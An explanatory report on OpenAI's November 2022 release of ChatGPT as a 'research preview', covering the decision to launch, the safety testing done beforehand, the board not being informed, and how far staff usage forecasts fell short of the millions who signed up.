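# ChatGPT as a "low-key research preview": OpenAI's usage forecasts and its safety preparation for the November 2022 launch

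## What OpenAI released in November 2022 and what it called it

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that replies to typed messages in conversational prose. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, released it to the public for free on 30 November 2022. The company called it a "research preview", meaning an unfinished release intended to gather feedback. A million people signed up in the first five days. The staff who built it had expected far fewer, and they had decided how much to test it before they knew how many people would sign up.

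OpenAI at that point was a research laboratory that also ran a small business. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded it as a nonprofit in 2015. It later added a for-profit arm to pay for computing, capped investors' returns from that arm, and left the nonprofit's board in control of the technology. Kahn (2023) put the staff at around 300 in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, a Fortune feature. In internal documents that Kahn saw, OpenAI projected revenue of just under $30 million for 2022 and a net loss of $544.5 million. Microsoft was covering much of the gap, having invested $1 billion in 2019 and a further $2 billion that became public only in January 2023. Applied, the group that turned research into products, was about two years old. Its engineering manager still described the company as a research lab at its core in The Pragmatic Engineer's *How does ChatGPT work*.

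### From text predictor to chatbot

ChatGPT descends from GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Such a model is a very large neural network trained to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. It continues whatever text it receives, which is often useful but is not the same as doing what a person asked. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team (the group working on getting AI to do what its users want), gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). If asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might produce text about gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it is predicting the text of a random web page. InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, produced a sentence about people going to the Moon and taking pictures.

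OpenAI trained ChatGPT using ratings from paid workers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method in three steps. First, contractors write good answers to sample prompts, and engineers train the model to imitate those answers. Contractors then rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, engineers train the first model by trial and error to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. For ChatGPT, OpenAI added conversations in which trainers wrote both the user's part and the assistant's. The model learns to refuse requests through the same procedure. When raters prefer a polite refusal to a harmful answer, the refusal gets a higher score, so the model refuses more often.

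The method made failures less common but did not eliminate them. Ouyang and colleagues, working with about 40 contractors, found that raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. On tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the supplied text, InstructGPT made something up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about a quarter fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but did no better on two standard tests of bias. InstructGPT became the default model for OpenAI's customers in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT launched. At the time, Leike and his colleague Ryan Lowe warned in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that a model that is better at following instructions may also be easier to misuse, because it follows harmful ones too. They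 called getting a model to refuse those reliably "an important open research problem".

OpenAI trained ChatGPT from a model in the GPT-3.5 family, which followed GPT-3. That model had finished its own training in early 2022. OpenAI released another GPT-3.5 model, text-davinci-003, to developers on the Monday of launch week, two days before ChatGPT (VentureBeat, *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*, 2022). Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT on GPT-3, but Heaven (2023) called it a version of GPT-3.5 in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, a set of staff interviews for MIT Technology Review. Liam Fedus, a scientist on the project, told Heaven that ChatGPT and InstructGPT came from the same language model, and OpenAI called the two "sibling" models. When staff judged ChatGPT's risks, they reasoned from the fact that closely related models were already in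 use.

### From developers to the public

Developers had already been using those relatives through OpenAI's API, which let them send text to the models and build the replies into their own programs. The API opened in June 2020 and was the company's first commercial product. By March 2021, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), tens of thousands of developers were building on it, more than 300 applications ran on GPT-3, and the system was generating 4.5 billion words a day. Before ChatGPT, the models' text appeared mostly inside other companies' products.

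OpenAI had placed controls on that access. When it dropped the API's waitlist in November 2021, OpenAI (2021) described reviewing applications before they went live, monitoring for misuse, and giving developers a free content filter. It also published a list of forbidden content that included hate, harassment, spam, political campaigning and malware. Once the waitlist was gone, individuals in supported countries could sign up and use the Playground, a web page for trying out the models, so strictly speaking ChatGPT did not give the public its first access to this technology.

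With ChatGPT, OpenAI was addressing a new audience. Heaven noted that the company had not pitched any of the earlier versions to the public. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who worked on ChatGPT, told Heaven that it scored about the same as the earlier models on standard benchmarks but was more accessible and usable. Leike said the same basic models had been available through the API for almost a year. ChatGPT let anyone with a free account hold a conversation with one.

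On the API, people usually reached the model through a developer's product, and OpenAI could review the developer's declared purpose before the product went live. That control had no equivalent for ChatGPT, which was OpenAI's own application and had no particular purpose to review. People could ask it for anything, so any safeguard against bad answers had to be in the model's training or in the filters around it.

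### The launch post and Altman's thread

In the post introducing ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) said it was releasing the system to get users' feedback and learn about its "strengths and weaknesses". Use would be free "during the research preview", which left room to charge for it later. OpenAI also called it a "research release" in the same post. Users could report bad outputs and content filter mistakes through the interface, and could enter a feedback contest to win up to $500 in API credits. OpenAI was especially interested in harmful outputs that might occur in "real-world, non-adversarial conditions", meaning when people were not trying to trick the model.

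The list of limitations ran longer than the account of how OpenAI had trained the model. It opened with the most serious one, that ChatGPT sometimes writes plausible-sounding answers that are wrong or make no sense. OpenAI gave three reasons why this was hard to fix:

- The reinforcement learning step has no source of truth to check answers against.
- Training the model to be more cautious makes it decline questions that it could have answered correctly.
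- Imitating human answers can mislead the model, because the right response depends on what the model has learned, and the person writing the example may know more or less than that.

The remaining items were less alarming, apart from the last. Slightly rewording a question could turn a failure to answer into a correct answer. The replies were too long, partly because trainers had preferred answers that looked comprehensive. The model usually guessed what an ambiguous question meant when it should have asked for clarification. It would also "sometimes respond to harmful instructions or exhibit biased behavior", despite its training and an automatic filter that OpenAI expected to miss some unsafe content and flag some safe content. VentureBeat reported an example the same day, in which a user asked for a nonfiction-style story about the health benefits of crushed glass and ChatGPT gave a harmful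 reply.

Altman, the chief executive, announced the launch in a short Twitter thread, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on its third anniversary. Altman called ChatGPT "an early demo of what's possible", with many limitations, and "very much a research release". He made a much larger claim for language interfaces in general, writing in the same thread that they "are going to be a big deal, i think". VentureBeat repeated "early demo" and put "big deal" in a subheading. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* described a chatbot in "a test phase" and added that Altman expected such models to matter a great deal in everyday computer use.

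New users saw the label again when they first opened ChatGPT. Undated screenshots of the opening screens are in *Appendix 2*, a supplementary file on ChatGPT's disclaimers hosted by the publisher Springer Nature. On the first screen, OpenAI called ChatGPT "a free research preview" and said it wanted outside feedback to improve its systems and make them safer. It warned that output could be incorrect, misleading, offensive or biased, and that the system was "not intended to give advice". On the next screen, it told users that trainers might read their conversations and asked them not to share sensitive information. The line about advice was somewhat at odds with the launch post, where the first sample conversation showed a user asking how to fix broken code and ChatGPT suggesting a fix.

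### "Research preview" and "low-key research preview"

OpenAI had used the label "research preview" earlier that year for a much smaller release. In April 2022 it began giving a limited number of trusted users access to DALL·E 2, a system that makes images from written descriptions. Analytics India Magazine's *Why is OpenAI slow in releasing its innovation to public* reported that access was capped at 400 people, 200 of them OpenAI employees. OpenAI said the cap allowed humans to review the images and study potential misuse. In May the company began admitting up to 1,000 people a week from a waitlist. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported that users had by then made over 3 million images, and that OpenAI's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of those downloaded or shared publicly. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations.

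DALL·E moved to a paid beta over the summer. When OpenAI removed the waitlist in September, DALL·E had more than 1.5 million active users, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). OpenAI had therefore run a service with over a million users before it released ChatGPT, but it had taken about five months to reach that size, admitting people at a pace it chose. It had also stopped calling DALL·E a "research preview" well before opening it to everyone. ChatGPT had that label when it launched, even though it was open to everyone from the first hour. Altman's announcement linked to a page where, as Kahn described it, anyone could sign up.

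OpenAI did not use the word "low-key" in the launch post or on the opening screens. Staff used the phrase "low-key research preview" internally, and it reached the public a year later through an article in The Atlantic by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel. According to the passage Willison (2023) quoted from the article, the phrase became an instant joke among staff once the usage numbers came in, and employees had it made into laptop stickers. Business Insider, looking back on ChatGPT's first twelve months, reported that the joke was still going.

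"Research preview" describes an unfinished product released in order to learn from it. Staff also thought of ChatGPT that way, Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven. The staff phrase adds "low-key," which describes the size of the launch and so implies a prediction about how many people would use it. That prediction had failed by the end of the first week, but the public label could still be accurate, because an unfinished product can attract a huge number of users.

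### Iterative deployment and the work around a launch

OpenAI presented ChatGPT as the latest step in its "iterative deployment" of AI systems, a policy of releasing systems early and correcting them based on observed use. OpenAI later argued in *How we think about safety and alignment* that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and that gradual releases also give society time to adapt.

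Experience with GPT-3 gave the policy some support. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), published that March, reported that staff had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse the model. Staff had prepared chiefly for political disinformation, but much of what they caught was other misuse, including spam for dubious medical products and role-played racist fantasies. They doubted that research alone would have taught them as much.

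The same document describes how OpenAI released models before ChatGPT. Before launch, it analyzed the risks, including through red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. It then started with a small user base, which it said was to learn about safety problems at that scale before any larger deployment. Both GPT-3 and InstructGPT began as private betas. OpenAI reviewed what customers meant to build and limited how much text they could generate and how fast. Moderation, the screening of text for harmful content, relied partly on classifiers, models that score a passage for things like hate speech or self-harm so that the system can flag or block it. Companies usually give the human part of moderation to a trust and safety team, which writes the usage rules, detects abuse and acts against accounts.

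Whether ChatGPT followed this sequence depends on what counts as the small stage. OpenAI ran an early-access programme with trusted users, and its staff and outside groups tried to break the model before launch. OpenAI could also count the months that GPT-3.5 models had spent on the API, which would make the November release the larger deployment. A weakness of this argument is that developers building products had mostly wanted the model to behave well, while many members of the public wanted to see what it would do if pushed. Heaven described the months after launch as the first time OpenAI had seen a language model used by tens of millions of such users.

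Agarwal told Heaven that the unwanted outputs found in testing were all of kinds that GPT-3.5 also produced, and that the risk "felt fine" for a research preview. That judgement could rest on the expected size of the audience, the unfinished status of the product, or the record of the earlier models, and each would need a different defence. It also raises the questions of whether OpenAI based the scale of its safety preparation on the light use it expected, and whether calling the release a research preview justified the amount of testing it received.

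## Deciding whether to release, in what form and under what name

OpenAI had a working chatbot months before it decided to release one, and for part of 2022 it had put the idea aside. The project grew out of WebGPT, a tool from December 2021 that searched the web and wrote answers. The team liked its conversational format and began building a similar interface for GPT-3.5, according to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024). Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told the venture capital firm a16z that the format appealed partly for safety reasons. OpenAI was looking for ways to stop its models from generating false information, and in a dialogue the user can correct the model and the model can express uncertainty.

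### From the shelf to a launch date

Early testers did not take to the chatbot. Brockman told Kahn that they were unsure what to talk to it about. OpenAI turned to expert chatbots for particular professions, but it lacked the right data to train them. Forbes, as quoted by Willison (2025), reported that OpenAI decided in the autumn of 2022 to shelve the general chatbot, and that the specialised versions then failed to catch on inside the company. Murati said the chatbot was also neglected because staff were more excited about GPT-4, the next and much stronger model, which OpenAI had already trained.

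In mid-November the executives changed their minds. According to a column by Kevin Roose of The New York Times, reprinted in full in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Picciano, 2023), an executive told staff to release a free public chatbot in two weeks. The order confused some of them, because they had spent the year working towards GPT-4 and planned to release it in early 2023 with a few chatbots based on it. ChatGPT came out thirteen days later, which puts the order at about 17 November. Parmy Olson places the announcement in early November in *Supremacy* (2024, chapter *Hello, ChatGPT*). But Liam Fedus and Christina Kim, two researchers on the project, also gave a mid-November date, telling The Verge that the final decision came about two weeks before the end of the month.

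Roose's sources gave two motives for the reversal. Some executives feared that a rival would release a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready, and executives also reasoned that quickly releasing one built on an older model would bring in feedback for improving the new one. Olson names the rival as Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded, and reports rumours that it was working on a chatbot. Karen Hao, who wrote a book about OpenAI, reports that Anthropic was not about to launch. Anthropic released its chatbot, Claude, on 14 March 2023, the same day that OpenAI released GPT-4. On those dates, OpenAI could have waited for GPT-4 without Anthropic releasing first, although Anthropic might have chosen a different date if ChatGPT had never appeared.

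Fedus and Kim credit John Schulman with the deciding vote. He and Altman pushed for an early release, and both thought it important to get AI into people's hands quickly. In other accounts, Altman played the larger role. The two versions could both be true if Schulman settled an argument within the team and Altman wanted the launch anyway.

The team, about a dozen people by Olson's count, cancelled its Thanksgiving plans to work. Kim said they had already built much of the system but had not tested it for security weaknesses, so red-teaming took up a good deal of the fortnight. Nick Turley, who led the product side, said on OpenAI's podcast (2025) that the team was determined to get feedback as fast as possible and resisted adding features. ChatGPT launched without a conversation history, though the team expected to want one, and it was the first feature users asked for.

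The December holidays served as a deadline. Turley remembered planning to release ChatGPT before the break and look afterwards at what people had done with it. He also told The Verge that he would "certainly not" have wanted to ship just before a holiday had he known it would be a big deal. This is unusually direct evidence that the expectation of light use influenced the launch. But he was speaking in hindsight about the launch date and staffing, so his remark does not show that OpenAI would have tested the model for longer had it expected heavy use.

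### The options and the case for each

**Waiting for GPT-4** was the existing plan. GPT-4 was more capable, and the team was already developing features for it such as web browsing. Kim and Fedus recalled colleagues who wanted to wait for something more polished, having watched other companies' half-finished bots fail. As it turned out, waiting would have delayed the launch by about fifteen weeks. There was also a reasonable safety argument against waiting. It was arguably better to introduce the public to general chatbots with a model whose relatives developers had been using for months than with a stronger one that nobody outside OpenAI had tried. OpenAI could then fix some of the failures before they appeared in GPT-4.

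**A narrow tool** for meetings, writing or coding would have dealt with the testers' complaint, since people know what to ask a coding assistant. OpenAI had evidence that this could work. Its Codex model powered GitHub Copilot, a program that suggests code as a programmer types. Olson reports that early in 2022 Microsoft's chief executive was telling people that Copilot wrote up to 20% of some programmers' code. A narrow purpose also gives testers less to check and makes misuse easier to recognise. But the expert chatbots had just failed, and Schulman argued for keeping the focus broad. A narrow tool would also have taught OpenAI little about what people wanted from a general assistant.

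**A larger private test** was the option closest to OpenAI's earlier practice. The existing test had reached only about 50 friends and relatives. OpenAI could have let people in from a waitlist, as it had done with DALL·E 2 that spring. The great advantage of a waitlist is that OpenAI would not have had to forecast demand, because it would have controlled how many people were exposed to the model's flaws.

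A waitlist means slower feedback from a less typical group of users, and perhaps less publicity, although DALL·E 2 was trending on Twitter within days of a launch that let in only a few hundred people. The Verge's account of the team's debate covers the options of waiting, polishing the product and offering narrower tools, but does not mention a waitlist.

Altman and Schulman wanted to **open ChatGPT to everyone**. According to Olson, Altman argued that hundreds of OpenAI staff had already tested and vetted ChatGPT, and that people needed to get used to AI gradually before GPT-4 arrived. A public release would also reach users no researcher would think to recruit and reveal uses nobody at OpenAI had planned for.

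These are decent arguments for releasing something soon and keeping it general, but weaker ones for not limiting the number of users. OpenAI could have admitted the public in batches and still collected varied feedback, while letting people adjust more gradually than they did. A cap looks pointless only if the aim was to avoid any delay or if few people were expected to come. If staff expected tens of thousands of users, open access must have seemed nearly the same as a generous waitlist.

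Altman's point about staff testing is also weaker than it seems. OpenAI had between 300 and 375 employees, so "hundreds" would mean most of the company. Many had presumably tried a prototype, which is useful, but employees who chat with a model out of curiosity are not vetting it for release.

### Doubts before the launch

Meta's recent failures gave OpenAI a reason to hesitate. In mid-November, Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientific writing, and took it down after three days because it was generating false research. Another Meta chatbot, BlenderBot, had flopped earlier in the year. The OpenAI team knew that ChatGPT shared Galactica's main fault. Kim recalled that ChatGPT was prone to making things up, and Fedus recalled that it could not do arithmetic.

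Galactica could have been a reason to delay, but two more weeks of work would not have fixed ChatGPT's tendency to invent facts. OpenAI instead promised less than Meta had. Olson is harsher than OpenAI's launch post about the choice not to make the model more cautious, writing that the researchers calibrated the chatbot to sound more authoritative even though this meant it would state some falsehoods.

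Most of the doubts staff later described were about whether ChatGPT was any good. Nolan's *OpenAI staff didn't think ChatGPT would be 'useful'* quotes Brockman's remark, from Forbes, that "none of us were that enamored by it". Some employees thought a chatbot built on a two-year-old model would bore people. Murati said that a week before the launch "we were worried that it wasn't good enough", and Kim remembered the team expecting either indifference or contempt.

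The night before the launch, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a cofounder, asked the model ten difficult questions. Mark Chen, who later became chief research officer, recalled on OpenAI's podcast that Sutskever found perhaps five of the answers acceptable, and that the team had to decide whether to launch at all. Chen did not say what the questions were.

Sutskever's ten questions are very weak evidence of how often the model gave acceptable answers. Even if he had drawn them at random, five acceptable answers would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%, and he had deliberately picked hard questions. Chen told the story to show that people who build models get used to them and stop noticing what is impressive. That is a fair point about usefulness, and the public did find the chatbot useful. But a model can be useful to millions of people and still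 give some of them harmful answers. According to Chen, the question that night was how the world would respond to the model's quality.

Olson reports that some employees were uncomfortable releasing the tool so quickly because they did not know how the public might misuse such a fluent and capable model. The Atlantic's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT* (2025) also describes employees who were nervous that the company was rushing out an unfinished product. Neither account gives the employees' names or number.

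### The name, the label and who was told

Until about the day before launch, OpenAI planned to call the chatbot "Chat with GPT-3.5". The name shows that staff saw the release as a way to chat with a model that already existed. Turley said they shortened it because it would be hard to pronounce.

The phrase "low-key research preview" was based on the idea that the chatbot was an existing model with an easier interface. Schulman, Leike and Andrew Mayne, the host of OpenAI's podcast, all thought of it that way. Mayne remembered a meeting where staff discussed the phrase.

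Managers also used the phrase to reassure staff. According to Olson, OpenAI's leaders told employees that this would not be a product launch, and The Atlantic reports that they instructed employees not to frame it as one. For engineers, the label meant that an outage would be forgivable. Turley described the release as a research preview with "no guarantees" that might go down. The label also meant, for employees worried about misuse, that the release was small and provisional. But OpenAI had set no limit on sign-ups, so the only basis for expecting a small release was its usage forecast.

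Because the launch was low-key, many people inside OpenAI missed it. Hao and Warzel reported in their 2023 Atlantic article, in the passage quoted by Willison (2023), that many employees who were not directly involved, including some in safety functions, did not realise it had happened. Olson's account is so similar that the two reports may share a source.

OpenAI did involve safety staff in ChatGPT, since Agarwal and Leike both worked on it. It is still serious if the people who watch for abuse had not heard about the launch, because they could hardly have prepared for it. None of these accounts establishes whether a "product launch" would have triggered a formal notice or review that a "research preview" did not.

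### What the board knew

At least some members of OpenAI's nonprofit board, which was supposed to oversee the company, learned of ChatGPT after the public did. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who sat on the board until November 2023, said on a TED podcast in May 2024, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (Fortune, 2024). She gave this as an example of Altman withholding information from directors.

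OpenAI did not deny Toner's account. Bret Taylor, by then the board's chair, replied that OpenAI was disappointed to see Toner "revisit these issues", BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. He added that an independent review had found that the old board did not fire Altman over concerns about product safety or security, according to PYMNTS. That finding addresses why the directors dismissed Altman a year after the launch, not Toner's account.

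More testimony came in spring 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland. Musk, a cofounder, accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. In a recorded deposition, Toner said she learned of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) covered her testimony and that of Shivon Zilis, another former director, who said the entire board had "voiced extreme concern" at the lack of any communication about the release. Zilis said the matter came up at a board meeting, according to The Verge's *OpenAI* page (Lopatto, Peters and Field, 2026).

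Zilis is not a neutral witness. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. OpenAI's lawyer also mocked her for recalling messages at trial that she had not remembered in her deposition. But Toner's account does not depend on hers, and Toner had given it publicly two years earlier. A press report on the trial, *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, also says Altman did not tell the board of the decision to launch.

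Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he agreed with the witnesses, including Toner, who had testified that he misled or deceived people. Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree, according to The Mendocino Voice. His denial was general and did not mention the launch. The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported. The verdict did not depend on whether the board knew about ChatGPT.

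There is therefore good evidence that OpenAI gave its outside directors, whose job was to check on management, no advance notice of the release. They found out from the internet. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also directors, but all three knew, and Sutskever had been testing the model the night before.

Not briefing the board could have been innocent, since a chief executive might not think to tell directors about a new interface to an old model that only a few tens of thousands of people were expected to try. This is less convincing if the executives were hurrying to get ahead of a competitor, because a supervisory board would expect to hear about that even if the product seemed minor.

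### Research purpose or competitive release

Murati gives the strongest evidence that the label described a real purpose. She told a16z that OpenAI had decided to spend six months on the alignment and safety of GPT-4, and that giving researchers access to ChatGPT was one of the main ways to help with that work. She was speaking after the release had succeeded and had an interest in presenting the decision favorably. But Roose's anonymous sources, speaking two months after the launch, also said that executives wanted feedback for the next model. The product was also consistent with that purpose, since it was free, had few features, and soon began to change in response to complaints, for example about answers that were too long.

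Murati's account fits less well with the way OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the original intent was to hear from researchers, a private release to them would have been enough. Her account also doesn't fully explain the hurry. Feedback had to come quickly to be useful because GPT-4 was due early in 2023, and the holidays were close, but neither fact was new in November. Fear of a rival explains why OpenAI suddenly set a launch date two weeks away for a chatbot it had shelved that autumn. Roose and The Atlantic both report that fear, along with the wish to learn from users.

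Fundraising is a weaker explanation for the release. OpenAI was raising a large funding round when it launched ChatGPT, and Kahn noted that a cynic might connect the two. OpenAI called the timing a coincidence. Brockman remembered the launch as a Hail Mary, and executives who expected a success big enough to impress investors would probably not have described it that way.

OpenAI wanted feedback, and it also wanted to be first. The "research preview" label was honest about the wish for feedback. It also made a hurried release easier to accept, because leaders could tell colleagues who thought the launch was too fast that it was not really a launch. They may have believed this themselves if they expected very few people to use ChatGPT.

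## Forecasting how many people will use it

Everyone at OpenAI who has described the launch remembers expecting far fewer people than the million who signed up in five days, but their accounts differ on how many fewer. The number matters because a company would reasonably prepare differently for 10,000 users than for 100,000.

### What staff guessed

Altman was the first to quantify the error. At an investors' event in San Francisco in January 2023, he said he had expected about a tenth as many users, according to Tech Monitor. In November 2023, The Atlantic reported a betting pool on first-week users, with a top guess of 100,000, in the passage Willison quoted. The Verge later described a poll on OpenAI's Slack in which most guesses fell between 10,000 and 50,000. Karen Hao reports in her book on OpenAI that staff guesses ranged from a few thousand to tens of thousands of users by the weekend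 after the Wednesday launch. She also reports that OpenAI set aside server capacity for 100,000 users.

| Account | Published | Measure | Number | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, in Tech Monitor | January 2023 | His own expectation | About a tenth of actual users | Not stated |
| The Atlantic, in Willison | November 2023 | Highest bet in a staff pool | 100,000 | First week |
| The Verge | December 2024 | Most guesses in a Slack poll | 10,000 to 50,000 | Not stated |
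| Hao's book | 2025 | Staff guesses | A few thousand to tens of thousands | By the first weekend |
| Hao's book | 2025 | Server capacity | 100,000 users | At launch |

The reports conflict most clearly on the highest guess. According to The Verge, someone suggested that ChatGPT might reach a million users, and colleagues called this wildly optimistic. The Atlantic reported a top bet of 100,000. Both reports could be true, since people can suggest a number in a chat without betting on it, and the million may have had no deadline. The Verge later calls the million OpenAI's most ambitious target, which overstates a suggestion that colleagues had dismissed.

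Altman's estimate is harder to compare with the others because he didn't say what it was a tenth of. A tenth of the one million users ChatGPT had in its first week is 100,000, which matches the top of the betting pool. But by the time he spoke, ChatGPT probably had tens of millions of users, and a tenth of that would be several million, far more than in any other account. Kahn quoted him at the same event as saying "one order of magnitude less of hype", so Altman may not have been referring to a user count.

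### How far to trust the recollections

The table suggests more independent witnesses than there are. Hao co-wrote the Atlantic article, so it and the book may share sources. The article drew on interviews with ten current and former employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Saga at OpenAI*, but its account of the betting pool comes from just one of them. The Verge interviewed four named staff members two years after the launch, but it doesn't report who described the Slack poll, how many people voted, or what period their guesses covered.

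The witnesses also had interests that could have shaped their accounts. A surprise success makes a good story for the company, and it excuses crashes and thin preparation. An anonymous employee speaking to The Atlantic in November 2023, just after the board dismissed Altman, might have wanted to make management look careless. These motives conflict, but both kinds of witness gave low numbers, which is some reason to believe them.

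Staff memories of the launch are imprecise. Altman recalled that by two o'clock on launch day it was clear that "something big was about to happen", according to MediaPost's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Shares ChatGPT 'A-ha' Moments*. Fedus told The Verge that the team realised it the next day. On OpenAI's podcast, Turley said he spent the first day wondering whether the dashboard was broken. On the second he suspected a local craze among Japanese Reddit users, on the third he expected it to die off, and on the fourth he finally accepted that it would last. He added that everyone remembers the period slightly differently. Their accounts of how long the team took to recognise the launch's success range from hours to days, so their memory of a poll figure could easily be off by a factor of two.

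OpenAI's actions before the launch are better evidence of what it expected than people's later recollections. It released ChatGPT shortly before a holiday and, if Hao is right, bought capacity for 100,000 people. Turley said on the podcast BG2Pod that ChatGPT was a demo the company intended to wind down after a month. A company that expected millions of users is unlikely to have planned this way. Most staff therefore very likely expected fewer than 100,000 users in the first week, though the evidence is not enough to tell whether the typical guess was 10,000 or 50,000.

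### Why the forecast was low

Staff based their forecasts mainly on the model, which was close to what developers already had, and saw little new to get excited about. In a first-anniversary post quoted in Teo's *ChatGPT just turned one*, Brockman wrote that the team had expected the "real moment of excitement" to come with GPT-4. Altman made the same argument even after the launch had proved it wrong, saying at the January event that the step from GPT-3 to ChatGPT "should have been predictable" and that he wanted to work out why he had been "miscalibrated".

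The argument confuses how often a model will give a bad answer with how many people will ask for one. Another model with similar abilities is a fair guide to the first but a much poorer guide to the second. Developers had needed an account on a technical platform and some idea of what to do with it, so OpenAI could learn little from their numbers about demand for a free web page where anyone could type a question. The guesses in the Slack poll were about the size of OpenAI's existing audience, since tens of thousands of developers were building on GPT-3 by 2021. Staff may have based their guesses on the users they already had.

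Direct evidence also pointed to a small audience. OpenAI had demonstrated a chatbot earlier in 2022 at Build, Microsoft's developer conference, and The Verge reports that it generated virtually no buzz. But people at Build watched someone else use the chatbot, and much of ChatGPT's appeal came from trying it on one's own problems.

OpenAI also tested ChatGPT privately with about 50 friends and relatives. Turley emailed each of them every day to ask how it was going. Fedus, who could not recall exact figures, thought about 10% used it daily.

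Ten per cent of the 50 testers is five people, and even if OpenAI had picked the testers at random, that result would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 22%. The testers were also friends of the staff, and a daily email from the head of product presumably prompted a few of them to log on. The sample was too small and too close to the company to support much of a conclusion in either direction.

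The private test also measured the wrong thing for forecasting sign-ups. A test among invited people can show how many keep using a product once they have it, but first-week sign-ups depend on how many people hear about the product and are curious enough to try it. Someone who tried ChatGPT once, posted a screenshot and never returned would count as a failure in the private test, but after a public release that screenshot might bring in a hundred others. Schulman remembered his Twitter feed filling with ChatGPT screenshots in the days after the release. He said he had expected the chatbot to gain a following, but not to become popular with the general public.

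### Signs that pointed the other way

Kim remembered two of the 50 testers, both company founders, using ChatGPT for 12 to 16 hours a day each. Such heavy users can't be seen in an average. If the other 48 testers had averaged ten minutes a day, or eight hours in total, the two founders would have accounted for at least three quarters of all the time spent on the prototype.

Anyone thinking about safety should have been interested in total use, because a given failure rate produces more failures the more a service is used. Total use depends on how many people come, how much each of them types and how long the service stays up. All the staff guesses were about the number of people. Two of the 50 users were extremely heavy ones, which suggested that use per person could be large. How long the service would stay up was also uncertain, because OpenAI planned to close the demo after a month but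 was free to drop that plan.

OpenAI had a similar signal from developers. Altman's January 2025 blog post *Reflections* says the company had watched people use the Playground and "knew that developers were really enjoying talking to the model". At the January 2023 event, he had said he believed people wanted to interact with these models through dialogue, and that he had expected someone else to build such a product during the ten months or so that the model was available. He said this after the launch, so hindsight may have shaped his memory of what he believed. If he did believe it in November 2022, he had a reason to expect a large audience but didn't turn it into a numerical forecast.

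OpenAI also had DALL·E 2 as a comparison, which had more than 1.5 million active users when the company dropped its waitlist in September. It was the best comparison available because it was a recent OpenAI system that ordinary people could use by typing a sentence. Staff could reasonably object that pictures spread more easily on social media than text does, which would justify a lower estimate for ChatGPT but not dismissing a million users as absurd.

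### How many people came

The one million figure is poorly sourced. Korzekwa (2023), who checked the claims about ChatGPT's growth, could trace it only to a tweet by Altman, while The Atlantic credited a tweet by Brockman. Both men had a product to promote. Korzekwa saw no strong reason to doubt the number, but neither man specified in his tweet what counted as a user. A commenter on Korzekwa's article asked whether the count included every account that had tried even one prompt, and pointed out that people who abuse free services open new accounts as fast as the company bans their old ones. Even if half the million were duplicate or idle accounts, the remainder would be five times the highest bet in the pool.

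Estimates of ChatGPT's use in its first two months are disputed. The investment bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly active users in January 2023, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023). UBS used data from Similarweb, a company that estimates website traffic from outside, and put average daily visitors that month at about 13 million. It estimated 57 million users for the end of December, as ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023) reported. At about the same time, The New York Times cited two people with knowledge of the numbers and reported much lower figures of more than 30 million users and roughly five million visits a day. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, thought the Times figures were much more reliable because Similarweb bases its estimates on information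 from some browser extensions.

Part of the gap could come from definitions, since someone who opens the website, finds it at capacity and leaves is a visitor but not a user. But the two sources also give different figures for visits. Similarweb's *ChatGPT Tops 25 Million Daily Visits*, which appeared in the same week as the UBS estimate, gives a figure five times the one from the newspaper's sources. The 30 million is probably the more accurate count of users, since it came from people who had apparently seen OpenAI's own numbers. It is also more relevant to safety, because a visitor who never gets past the login page can't receive a harmful answer. Either number is at least 600 times as large as most of the guesses in the Slack poll, although staff were presumably guessing about days or weeks rather than two months.

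The later figures also make the private test look better. If ChatGPT had 100 million users in January and 13 million visitors on an average day, about 13% of its users visited on such a day. The newspaper's figures give about 17%, if each visit came from a different person. The 10% that staff found discouraging among their friends was therefore not far below the rate after launch. The test roughly matched how often people would return, but staff took it as a sign that few people would use ChatGPT at all.

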